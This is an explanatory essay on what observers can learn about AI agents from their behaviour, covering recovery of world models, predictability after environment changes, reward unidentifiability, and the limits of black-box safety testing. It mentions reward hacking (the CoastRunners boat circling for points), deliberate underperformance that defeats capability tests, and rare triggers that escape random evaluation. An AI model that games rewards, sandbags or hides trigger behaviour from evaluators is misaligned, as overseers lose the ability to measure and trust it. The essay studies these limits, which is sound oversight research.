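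Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. Instead of asking about totals, the observer can ask the robot to choose between one restart and s failures in a row. If the button works with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240. A perfect agent will prefer the failures for s = 3 and the restart for s = 4, so the observer can infer that the true probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. In this example, that range is narrower than the one the original questions gave with ten presses.

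An observer who can look inside the agent may need fewer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn no explicit model but store a value for each action in each state. This value is the total reward the agent expects to follow from the action. In a maze with one exit, the values show how far each step leaves the agent from the exit. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the observer needs the agent's values for further goals to tell which of them a step leads to.

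Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without randomness, one goal is enough to recover an agent's world model if the goal's rewards leave no ties, while a random world may need as many goals as it has states. In a small four-room maze, they recovered a nearly perfect model with one goal when nothing was random, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course and 20 when the agent sometimes teleported. Agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Unlike those in the earlier experiments, these agents had no explicit model, but the observer has to read their stored values and not just watch what they do.

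Real observers can rarely ask unlimited questions and get exact answers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem, and notes that the method behind a closely related theorem needs unlimited exact queries.

### When the environment changes

A model that is good enough for every goal in one environment may not be good enough if the environment changes. Suppose an agent knows how often patients have each combination of blood pressure and recovery under each treatment. It can choose treatments well without knowing whether blood pressure affects recovery or recovery affects blood pressure. But it needs to know which if another drug changes the patients' blood pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. *An Illustrated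 Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains an earlier theorem about new environments, which says that an agent that responds well to enough different disturbances must have learned the causes of whatever it is trying to control.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about such a change using only records of the original environment. These records show the circumstances, the agent's decisions and the results, and there are enough of them to give the exact probability of every result after every decision. The observer also knows what the agent is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent makes the best decision according to its internal model, and that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the original environment. They call such an agent "grounded".

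The agent is *weakly predictable* after the change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no internal model that fits the records would make that decision the best choice. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

### Two models of the same patients

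To illustrate the problem, Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but neither the observer nor the AI can see a patient's type. Blood pressure has two levels, also labelled 0 and 1. The next table shows each type's blood pressure and whether each treatment works.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
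|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

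Two possible internal models, A and B, agree with every entry in that table but disagree about what happens once blood pressure is fixed:

| Patient type | A: treatment 0 | A: treatment 1 | B: treatment 0 | B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | works | fails | works |
| 2 | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 3 | fails | works | works | fails |
| 4 | works | works | works | works |
| 5 | fails | works | works | fails |
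| Success rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, and nobody has seen those patients at level 1. Records of another million patients from the same hospital would fit both models equally well.

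### When the observer can rule a decision out

The records limit how much the AI's expected success rate for treatment 1 can differ from its expected rate for treatment 0. Among the 40% of patients already at level 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half, which puts treatment 1 ahead by 0.2 of the whole population. The other 60% could all do well on treatment 1 and badly on treatment 0, or the reverse, so treatment 1's rate minus treatment 0's lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the difference could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

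The main theorem of Bellot and colleagues turns this calculation into an exact test. To see whether a decision can be ruled out, the observer considers the internal model most favourable to it, in which the decision always succeeds in the unseen cases and the alternative always fails. If the alternative still does better, the agent will not make that decision. Otherwise, the decision does better than the alternative under some internal model that fits the records.

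The test is easiest to pass when the change produces conditions that were already common. Suppose 80% of patients had been at level 1, and treatment 1 had worked for patients making up 70% of the population and treatment 0 for 30%. Treatment 1's known lead of 40 percentage points would exceed the unseen 20%, so the AI would be certain to choose it. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patients, the test can succeed only when more than half of them were already at the new level, because the lead can't be larger than the group it comes from.

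Bellot and colleagues also calculate how the range changes under other assumptions. In the next table, a positive difference again favours treatment 1.

| Assumption | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the records exactly | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
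| It moves to an older population, 90% of whom are at level 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | 1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | 1 |

In the last case the records are no help. Bellot and colleagues prove that this is true of any grounded agent that knows only which part of its environment has changed. The third row is a mild case of a larger problem, which is that an observer who knows nothing about what the agent wants can't narrow the range at all.

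### What the agent thinks is fair or harmful

The observer might also want to know whether the agent sees its own decisions as fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. An agent intends to be fair in this sense if its own model implies that changing the group would make no difference on average.

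An observer can never conclude from an agent's behaviour that it means to be unfair to a group, or that it is even close to being fair. If members of one group have an average result of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent may believe that they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group. The difference it believes group membership makes could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average result, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero.

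Beliefs about harm are slightly easier to infer. Bellot and colleagues define a patient as harmed by treatment 1 if the patient would have done better on treatment 0. In the original hospital, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0, and 40% do badly on treatment 1. Treatment 1 harms the patients in both groups, who could make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of all patients. In the table of patient types the figure is 20%, because only type 3 is in both groups, but the records don't show anyone's type. Bellot and colleagues say in their introduction that behaviour alone reveals neither what an agent thinks is fair nor what it thinks is harmful. Their theorems are more precise, because they give an observer at least a range for harm.

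### More data, more questions or a cleverer observer

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible. In both, the agent has a good model and the observer knows its goal. The main difference is that the observer in the optimistic theorem chooses the questions, while the observer in the pessimistic one has only records. If the medical AI accepted new goals, the observer could ask it to bet on how many of 25 patients taking the second drug would recover on each treatment. Its answers would distinguish model A from model B, as long as it acted consistently on its own beliefs. To find out only which treatment it would choose, the observer could show it one such patient and see what it prescribed.

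That test isn't always possible. The observer may need to know what an agent will do in a situation before it is safe to let the situation arise, or may be unable to imitate it convincingly. An agent that has never met patients on the second drug may also be badly wrong about them. Its answers would then reveal its beliefs but would be unreliable as medical guidance.

Records from other environments would help the observer, but more records of the same kind wouldn't, because the theorem already gives the observer exact probabilities. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has fixed some of the same variables. If the AI and the observer both knew the results of a trial of the second drug, the observer could predict the AI's choice.

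A cleverer observer with the same records couldn't narrow the range of −0.4 to 0.8, because for every value in it, some internal model fits the records. Cleverness might help with the older patients, where Bellot and colleagues don't claim their limits are the best possible. It has already helped with the either-or questions, where Cifuentes and Lu and colleagues got stronger guarantees by choosing or analysing the questions better. An observer could narrow the range with medical knowledge, for example if they knew that no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and recovery once age is taken into account. But that knowledge comes from outside the agent's behaviour, and the prediction fails if the agent doesn't share it.

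Even an observer who can freely choose the questions might not learn what the agent believes about harm. The observer can only ask it to bet on things that could happen, and a patient who receives treatment 1 cannot also receive treatment 0 instead. The agent would therefore place the same bets under two models that give the same results for each treatment but differ on which patients would have done better on the other one.

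## Inferring goals when the agent's rationality is unknown

The observer of the medical AI knew what the AI was trying to maximise and assumed that it made the best decision by its own model. An observer of an unfamiliar agent may know neither its goal nor how well it pursues that goal, and would then have to infer both from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine either.

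### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the agent wants, and gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner takes a reward function and returns a complete policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

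Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella on rainy mornings and leaves it at home on sunny ones. This policy covers two states and two actions, and at least five explanations fit it. The numbers in the table are rewards.

| Explanation | Rain, take it | Rain, leave it | Sun, take it | Sun, leave it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tastes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
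| Opposite tastes | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes it in rain and leaves it in sun, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |

A commuter with ordinary tastes values a dry journey at 1 and carrying the umbrella at -0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations degenerate. The indifferent planner contains the whole policy, so it needs no goal. The greedy planner maximises only the reward for the next action, and it is rewarded for doing whatever the commuter does. The anti-greedy explanation reverses both the greedy planner and its reward, so the behaviour stays the same.

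Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. The commuter might want to get soaked but have a planner that ignores that wish. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation.

The five explanations make the same predictions but imply different ways to help the commuter. A roof over the route would please someone with ordinary tastes, annoy someone with opposite tastes and make no difference to someone with no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper's loss, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible help. Whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst loss any helper could cause.

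### Why simpler explanations don't help

An observer might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, and show that this doesn't work. Given any pair that fits the policy, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If all this takes c bits, then

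K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. For example, if the true pair takes a million bits to describe and c is 500, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

The true pair also has an opposite that is about equally simple. It reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the signs back before using them. This adds two minus signs to the program, and the agent in this pair wants the opposite of what it wants in the true one.

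Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a believable account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to include the exact strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when someone argues with them. If the believable account takes 100 bits more than a degenerate one, the usual weighting favours the degenerate one by a factor of about 10³⁰.

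This part of the argument is weaker for a chess engine, because its search procedure and the goal of winning may together be about the shortest description of its moves. The degenerate pairs would then be roughly as simple as the true one, so simplicity would give the observer no clear reason to prefer any of them.

All these comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes an enormous program, but they would need to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their results apply to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner, take little code. Even small differences in program length matter under the usual weighting, because 20 extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by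 a factor of about a million. Whether the language's built-in search maximizes or minimizes may determine which of two opposite pairs needs the minus signs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture with half the policy written into the planner and half into the reward. However, in his note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and he considers it only suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine learning uses in practice.

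### Winning and losing with the same bet

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker hand in which an agent's goal is unclear even though nobody doubts that she is rational. Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold'em, where players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is just one of the 990 pairs he could be holding, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

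Alice may want the money. She may instead be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win.

| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob has the tens |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win | Call | Fold |
| She wants to lose | Fold | Call |

Alice calls, either because she judged the odds from the cards and wants to win, or because she judged them from Bob's confidence and wants to lose. Her call rules out the other two combinations of belief and goal, but Bob can't infer either her belief or her goal from it. The methods for inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices avoided this problem by assuming a goal.

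An observer could try to infer Alice's goal by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work for a human, but only because people already assume a great deal about one another.

Inferring Alice's preferences from her choices might not work if she knows that someone is studying her and cares what they conclude. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) finds that any behaviour by such a person is consistent with any preferences over the things she is choosing between. Her choices become informative again if the observer can assume that the value she puts on privacy adds to the value she puts on the things themselves.

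### When the planner is known

In machine learning, inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Its standard methods assume a planner, often one that usually picks the better action and sometimes picks a worse one. Several reward functions still fit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a whole family of them. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, and replace the reward r with

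r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s).

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and β is the discount factor, the present value to the agent of one unit of reward received one step later. If β is 0.9 and h is 10 at a mountain hut and 0 everywhere else, a hiker gains 9 for stepping to the hut and loses 10 for leaving it one step later. That loss is discounted to 9 at the time of the first step, so the two changes cancel and the hiker has no reason to choose a different route.

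A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if the planner, the discount factor and the effects of actions are all known, nothing else remains undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, where rewards for actions the agent never takes can also vary freely.

Rawat and Rust point out that one reward in the family is the logarithm of each action's probability. If the hiker goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 reproduce those frequencies. Like the greedy planner's reward, these rewards only restate the behaviour.

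The choice between these rewards matters once the environment changes. If a landslide diverts the path so that it no longer reaches the hut, a hiker with the altered reward still gains 9 for taking it and never loses that 9 later. That hiker may keep using a path that a hiker with the original reward would abandon.

An agent's mistakes can help an observer infer its preferences if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are still discovering what they like. One kind of agent ends up choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where β now measures how reliably it picks better options. If β is 1 and someone watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, a thriller is worth about 0.7 more to them than a comedy and 1.8 more than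 a documentary. If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero, they can learn its best option but can't be sure of learning how it values the others. For example, a flawless chooser would watch only thrillers, so its choices wouldn't show how it values comedies relative to documentaries. Greater competence can therefore make an agent's preferences harder to measure, even though it made the agent's world model easier to recover.

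Observing the agent in more than one environment removes much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which an observer can determine the reward that several agents share, up to a constant, by watching them act in different environments or with different discount factors. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that an observer who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a few experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible.

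Neither result solves Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an agent that always picks the best action for one reward behaves the same in every environment as an agent that always picks the worst action for the opposite reward. Observing the agent in more environments narrows down the reward for each planner the observer might assume, but it doesn't show which planner is right.

Experiments can sometimes distinguish between a few specified planners. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user choosing between options like slot machines, and an observer who sees the choices but not the payouts. If the user notices only half of their wins, machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time seem to them to pay out 40% and 20%. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs would choose in the same way between machines that actually paid out 40% and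 20%, so the observer can't tell the two users apart just by watching, however long they watch.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose. The observer can make a user's favourite machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user who discounts evidence against their favourite will keep playing. Biechy and colleagues note that the same test cannot identify the user who misses half of their wins, because that user sees every loss correctly. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still unknown.

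### Mistake or insight?

Armstrong and Mindermann write about people, and don't consider an observer who is weaker than the agent. Such an observer has a further difficulty.

Suppose a club player watches an unfamiliar chess program give up its queen. If the program is trying to win, the move is either a mistake or a strong sacrifice. If it is trying to lose, the move may serve that goal. The player can't tell a mistake from a strong sacrifice without knowing the best move, which weaker players often can't find, as the discussion of Deep Blue's surprising moves showed. The player also can't infer the program's goal without assuming it is competent, or judge its competence without assuming a goal. A grandmaster might be able to tell whether the sacrifice helps the program win, but not whether its goal is to win.

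Armstrong and Mindermann mention a real AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without ever finishing the course. It had found a bug that let it earn a high score by crashing round in circles. It was good at what its training had rewarded, but an observer who assumed it was trying to finish the race would have thought it hopeless.

Economists face the same problem when they study human experts. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may have underestimated the risk or may have been willing to accept it. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, explains that systematic mistakes are hard to find because researchers don't know what the decision makers want or know. He sets out assumptions under which researchers can still find such mistakes in the data.

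### What a track record adds

An observer who can't evaluate a program's moves can still see whether it wins. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring such successes by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it achieved. The smaller this fraction, the more impressive the result. If an aimless player would win half its games, twenty wins in a row would be a one-in-a-million result, or about 20 bits of optimisation.

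The calculation needs the agent's preferences, and an observer could invent some to suit any record. Any sequence of twenty coin flips has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, so an observer could always claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to judge the agent's power, then testing both on later outcomes. If the program wins its first ten games, the observer might guess that it wants to win and is good at it. An aimless player would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning the next ten. Guessing that a mind wanted the first ten coin flips, however, doesn't help predict the next ten.

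Inferring that an optimiser produced a result still requires some assumption about how competent optimisers are. One reader objected that if every real optimiser achieved at least 100 bits of optimisation, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimiser, however unlikely it was to happen by chance.

Twenty wins also fit a program whose goal is to lose but which always picks the worst move for that goal. It would have to find the same strong moves as a program whose goal is to win, so the observer can be confident that the program will keep winning without knowing which goal it has. The wins are strong evidence against an aimless player and against a competent one that is trying to lose.

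Different goals can also produce the same behaviour for a long time. A program's goal might be to win every game, or only those played before some large bet. The observer can't tell these goals apart until the bet, just as testing a machine on 1,000 inputs can't reveal that its behaviour changes after the thousandth.

Even recognising the skill behind an alien machine of unknown purpose requires some assumption about its builders' goals. In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that an observer must expect those goals to have some order, because if they changed at random from moment to moment, nothing the builders made would look skilful. A reader added that gears which stay together are a sign of good design only if the machine, unlike a bomb, is not supposed to fly apart.

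### Information from outside the behaviour

People's guesses about one another's goals often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Such assumptions can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

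A reader of Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he thought was a good reason to reject the idea that his goals were the opposite of ordinary human ones. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong reward is easy to reject, but there are so many wrong rewards that excluding them all amounts to writing the right one by hand.

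Another suggestion was to require that the planner be effective at achieving the reward. Its proposer noticed that this tends to select simple intermediate goals instead of final ones. Someone else raised the case where human actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people were effective might then conclude that they wanted that future.

Information about competence can replace the assumption that an agent is perfectly rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer knows a limit on how far each of several agents falls short of the best possible result. If a driver's routes are at most 5 points out of 100 worse than the best, the observer can discard any reward function that would make them 20 points worse. Each new driver may rule out more reward functions.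 Kim and colleagues prove that if the drivers' behaviour is varied enough and the limits are nearly exact, this can narrow down the reward about as far as watching a perfect driver would, even if none of the drivers is close to perfect. If a limit is too strict, the observer may discard the true reward.

Knowing the goal helps in the same way. Rawat and Rust report that researchers could infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming the players want to win the game and restricting the form those beliefs could take.

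An observer may also be able to look at how the agent was built. Armstrong and Mindermann write two possible programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money, as long as the variable labelled as the chance of winning does represent that. In a human brain or a trained neural network, the observer would first have to work out what each part represents.

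Even a complete and readable program may not be enough to infer an agent's goals. Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until someone else presses a switch, then press a second button until someone presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want to press the first button, so that the switch interferes with it, or the second, so that the switch lets it do what it wants. The switch may also change what it wants. A reader suggested looking at the agent's biology, because if using the switch made the agent less fit to survive and reproduce, the switch had probably damaged it. This assumes that an agent wants whatever the process that produced it selected for. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption about humans, whose goals are certainly not the same as what evolution selected for.

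## Estimating capability from performance

An observer can learn some of what an agent can do without knowing what it wants. If an unfamiliar chess program finds a forced checkmate in twelve moves, the observer knows it can find at least that one. If the program misses the checkmate, the observer learns much less, because the program may have had too little time, may have been trying to lose, or may find such checkmates nine times out of ten and have missed this one.

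Success proves an ability only when nothing else explains the success. Someone guessing at a question with four possible answers will be right a quarter of the time. Repeating the test soon makes luck an unlikely explanation, since five correct guesses in a row happen only about once in a thousand attempts. It is harder to rule out that the agent had already seen the answer, or that it took a shortcut that won't work on the next question.

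An agent may fail a task because of the test set-up rather than a lack of ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard "harness", the software that connects a model to the puzzles and lets it carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with a different connection, called a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that much of the benchmark was beyond the model.

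One success is enough to show that an agent can do something, but to show that it can't, an observer has to rule out every set-up, and there is only time to try a few. Outside knowledge can make a limited set of trials enough. With Moore's machines, for example, trying every input string up to a certain length is conclusive, but only if the observer already knows an upper limit on the number of states.

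Observers can at least search for successes systematically. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents a method for doing this and illustrates it with a game in which the player has to defeat a monster and escape through a door. The method gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through and translates them into the user's terms, such as "next to the monster". Each change from one described state to the next becomes a candidate capability. The method then tests when each capability works by instructing the agent to pass through chosen sequences of states. The user gets statements such as "if the player is next to the monster, the player can defeat it".

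The method requires a simulator and a fully visible game in which the same action always has the same effect. Even then, the list may be incomplete. An ability never becomes a candidate if none of the random tasks brings it out, and if two states have the same description in the user's vocabulary, the user can't learn that the agent treats them differently.

### What the examiner can tell apart

Mahran compares agents by which inputs they can tell apart, and uses the same idea to work out what a test can establish. Suppose an examiner who sees colours but not shapes has four cards: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the examiner shows a card and the examinee has to hand back one that looks the same to the examiner. The table shows how four examinees might reply to each card.

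| Examinee sees | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Colours the examiner gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square | red, red, blue, blue |
| Colour only | red circle | red circle | blue circle | blue circle | red, red, blue, blue |
| Shape only | red circle | red square | red circle | red square | red, red, red, red |
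| Neither | red circle | red circle | red circle | red circle | red, red, red, red |

The examinee that sees only colour passes with the same results as the one that sees both colour and shape, so the examiner can't tell that one sees more than the other. The examinee that sees only shape fails, because both circles look the same to it and it has to give them the same reply, which is wrong for one of them. The examiner can't distinguish this examinee from the one that sees nothing, even though it sees shape and the examiner doesn't.

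Mahran proves both halves in general. If an examinee makes every distinction the examiner makes, its perception is good enough to pass any test the examiner can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable answer. If it confuses two inputs that the examiner tells apart, it will fail the echo test on at least one of them, provided the examiner tries both. Passing the echo test therefore shows that the examinee makes at least the examiner's distinctions, though it may make any number of others.

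A more discerning examiner raises this floor, but more thorough testing does not. Adding a second examiner who sees only shapes would catch the examinee that sees only colour, since that examinee returns circles when shown squares, while adding another who sees only colours would not help. Mahran's rule is that an extra observer helps exactly when it can tell apart some pair that all the others confuse.

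The same reasoning applies to deliberate underperformance, so an observer who rules out an ability using tests alone must assume that the agent is cooperating.

The theory assumes that an agent's reply depends only on the present input. An examinee that remembered earlier cards could reply differently to two cards that look identical to it. The examiner must also try every input, which is impossible when the examinee is a chess engine or a language model. Random replies weaken the result only slightly. An examinee that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on both circles, and if the examiner shows each circle ten times, the chance of passing every time falls below one in a million.

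The theory also concerns what an observer can distinguish, not how skilled the observer is. A weak observer can recognise a very skilled agent if the result is easy to check, as when a club player can see only that the king is checkmated. But there is a limit to what an observer can learn from such results. A player rated 1,500 should expect about 0.06 points from a hundred games against an engine rated 2,800, and even less against one rated 3,600. The player will almost certainly lose nearly every game to both, and can't tell which is stronger without watching them play each other.

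The observer also can't find an upper limit on the agent's capability by asking it. An agent bases its report on what it perceives, so even an honest one can't identify two different inputs that it has always perceived as the same.

### Behaviour that random tests miss

Sometimes the examiner would recognise a behaviour immediately but never sees it. Suppose an agent does something in one situation in 10,000, and an observer tests it in 1,000 situations chosen at random. The chance of missing the behaviour every time is

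(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. The observer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If an AI system handles a million requests a day, though, the behaviour will appear about 100 times on the first day.

The behaviour appeared in none of the 1,000 tests, which shows with 95% confidence that it occurs in no more than about 0.3% of situations. This limit holds only if the agent continues to meet the same mixture of situations, and it doesn't show that the agent is incapable of the behaviour.

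Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks what happens when the mixture changes. A "black-box" evaluator sees only a system's inputs and outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a company tests a self-driving car mostly in good weather and sells it to someone who lives in a snowy region. Snow is what Srivastava calls a trigger, an input that sets off the unusual behaviour. The figures in the table are invented.

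| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the car |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Highest probability of a trigger in one test | 0.0001 |
| δ | Lowest probability of a trigger in actual use | 0.2 |
| m | Number of tests | 1,000 |
| ℓ₀ | Average loss without a trigger, from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| ℓ₁ | Average loss with a trigger, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| L | Difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | 1 |

The risk in actual use is the average loss there. If p is the true probability of a trigger in use, then

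R = pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀.

A car that always fails in snow has a risk of 0.2 for this customer, while one that copes with snow has a risk of 0. The two behave identically in every other kind of weather. Srivastava proves that, whatever method an observer uses to estimate the risk from random tests, the average error for at least one of the two cars will be no less than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m = (0.2/4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.045.

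This guarantee is conservative. In nine cases out of ten, the observer sees no snow and can't tell the cars apart. An estimate of 0.1 is then wrong by 0.1, whichever car it is.

The observer in this example has too little data, and 50,000 random drives would almost certainly include some snow. A sensible observer would instead choose to test the car in snow. Srivastava shows that choosing the tests doesn't always help, because the triggers may be scattered among the inputs without any pattern. Each new test then has the same probability ε of hitting one, however the observer chooses it. The guaranteed error in that case is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the figures above. The error is so small because scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as they are in tests.

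Triggers can be common in use and still escape every chosen test only if the inputs in actual use reflect information that the tester lacks. Srivastava proves that, if certain codes are secure, there is an extreme case in which every input in actual use is a trigger but a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. The proof would fail if the tester could run the code's easy direction, so it covers systems designed to be hard to test, not AI systems in general.

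An observer who can look inside the system has another kind of data. Suppose a probe of its internal state correctly clears a share α₀ of ordinary inputs and correctly flags a share α₁ of triggers. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. If the probe flags a share q of the inputs in actual use, the best estimate of the share of triggers is

(q − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

With α₀ = 0.9, α₁ = 0.8 and q = 0.24, this gives (0.24 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.2, the true figure for the car. The estimate doesn't depend on how rare triggers were in testing, but it needs inputs from actual use and a probe of known accuracy.

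### People judging better performers

The best-known evidence on whether people recognise performance better than their own comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In one of its studies, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test and estimated how they ranked among their fellow students. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 10th percentile on average, but they put their grammar ability at the 67th percentile and their test score at the 61st.

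Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the bottom quarter, 17 students, and the top quarter, 19 students. Each student marked five other students' tests that covered the range of scores, then estimated their own rank again. The weaker students marked less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.37 between their marks and the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the stronger students. The stronger students had underestimated their own rank, and they raised their estimates after seeing other people's answers. The weaker students did not lower their estimates, even though they had seen better answers than their own.

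These students had the relevant data but lacked the knowledge of grammar to use it, so showing them more tests of the same kind might not have helped. They could still partly tell good work from bad, since a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero.

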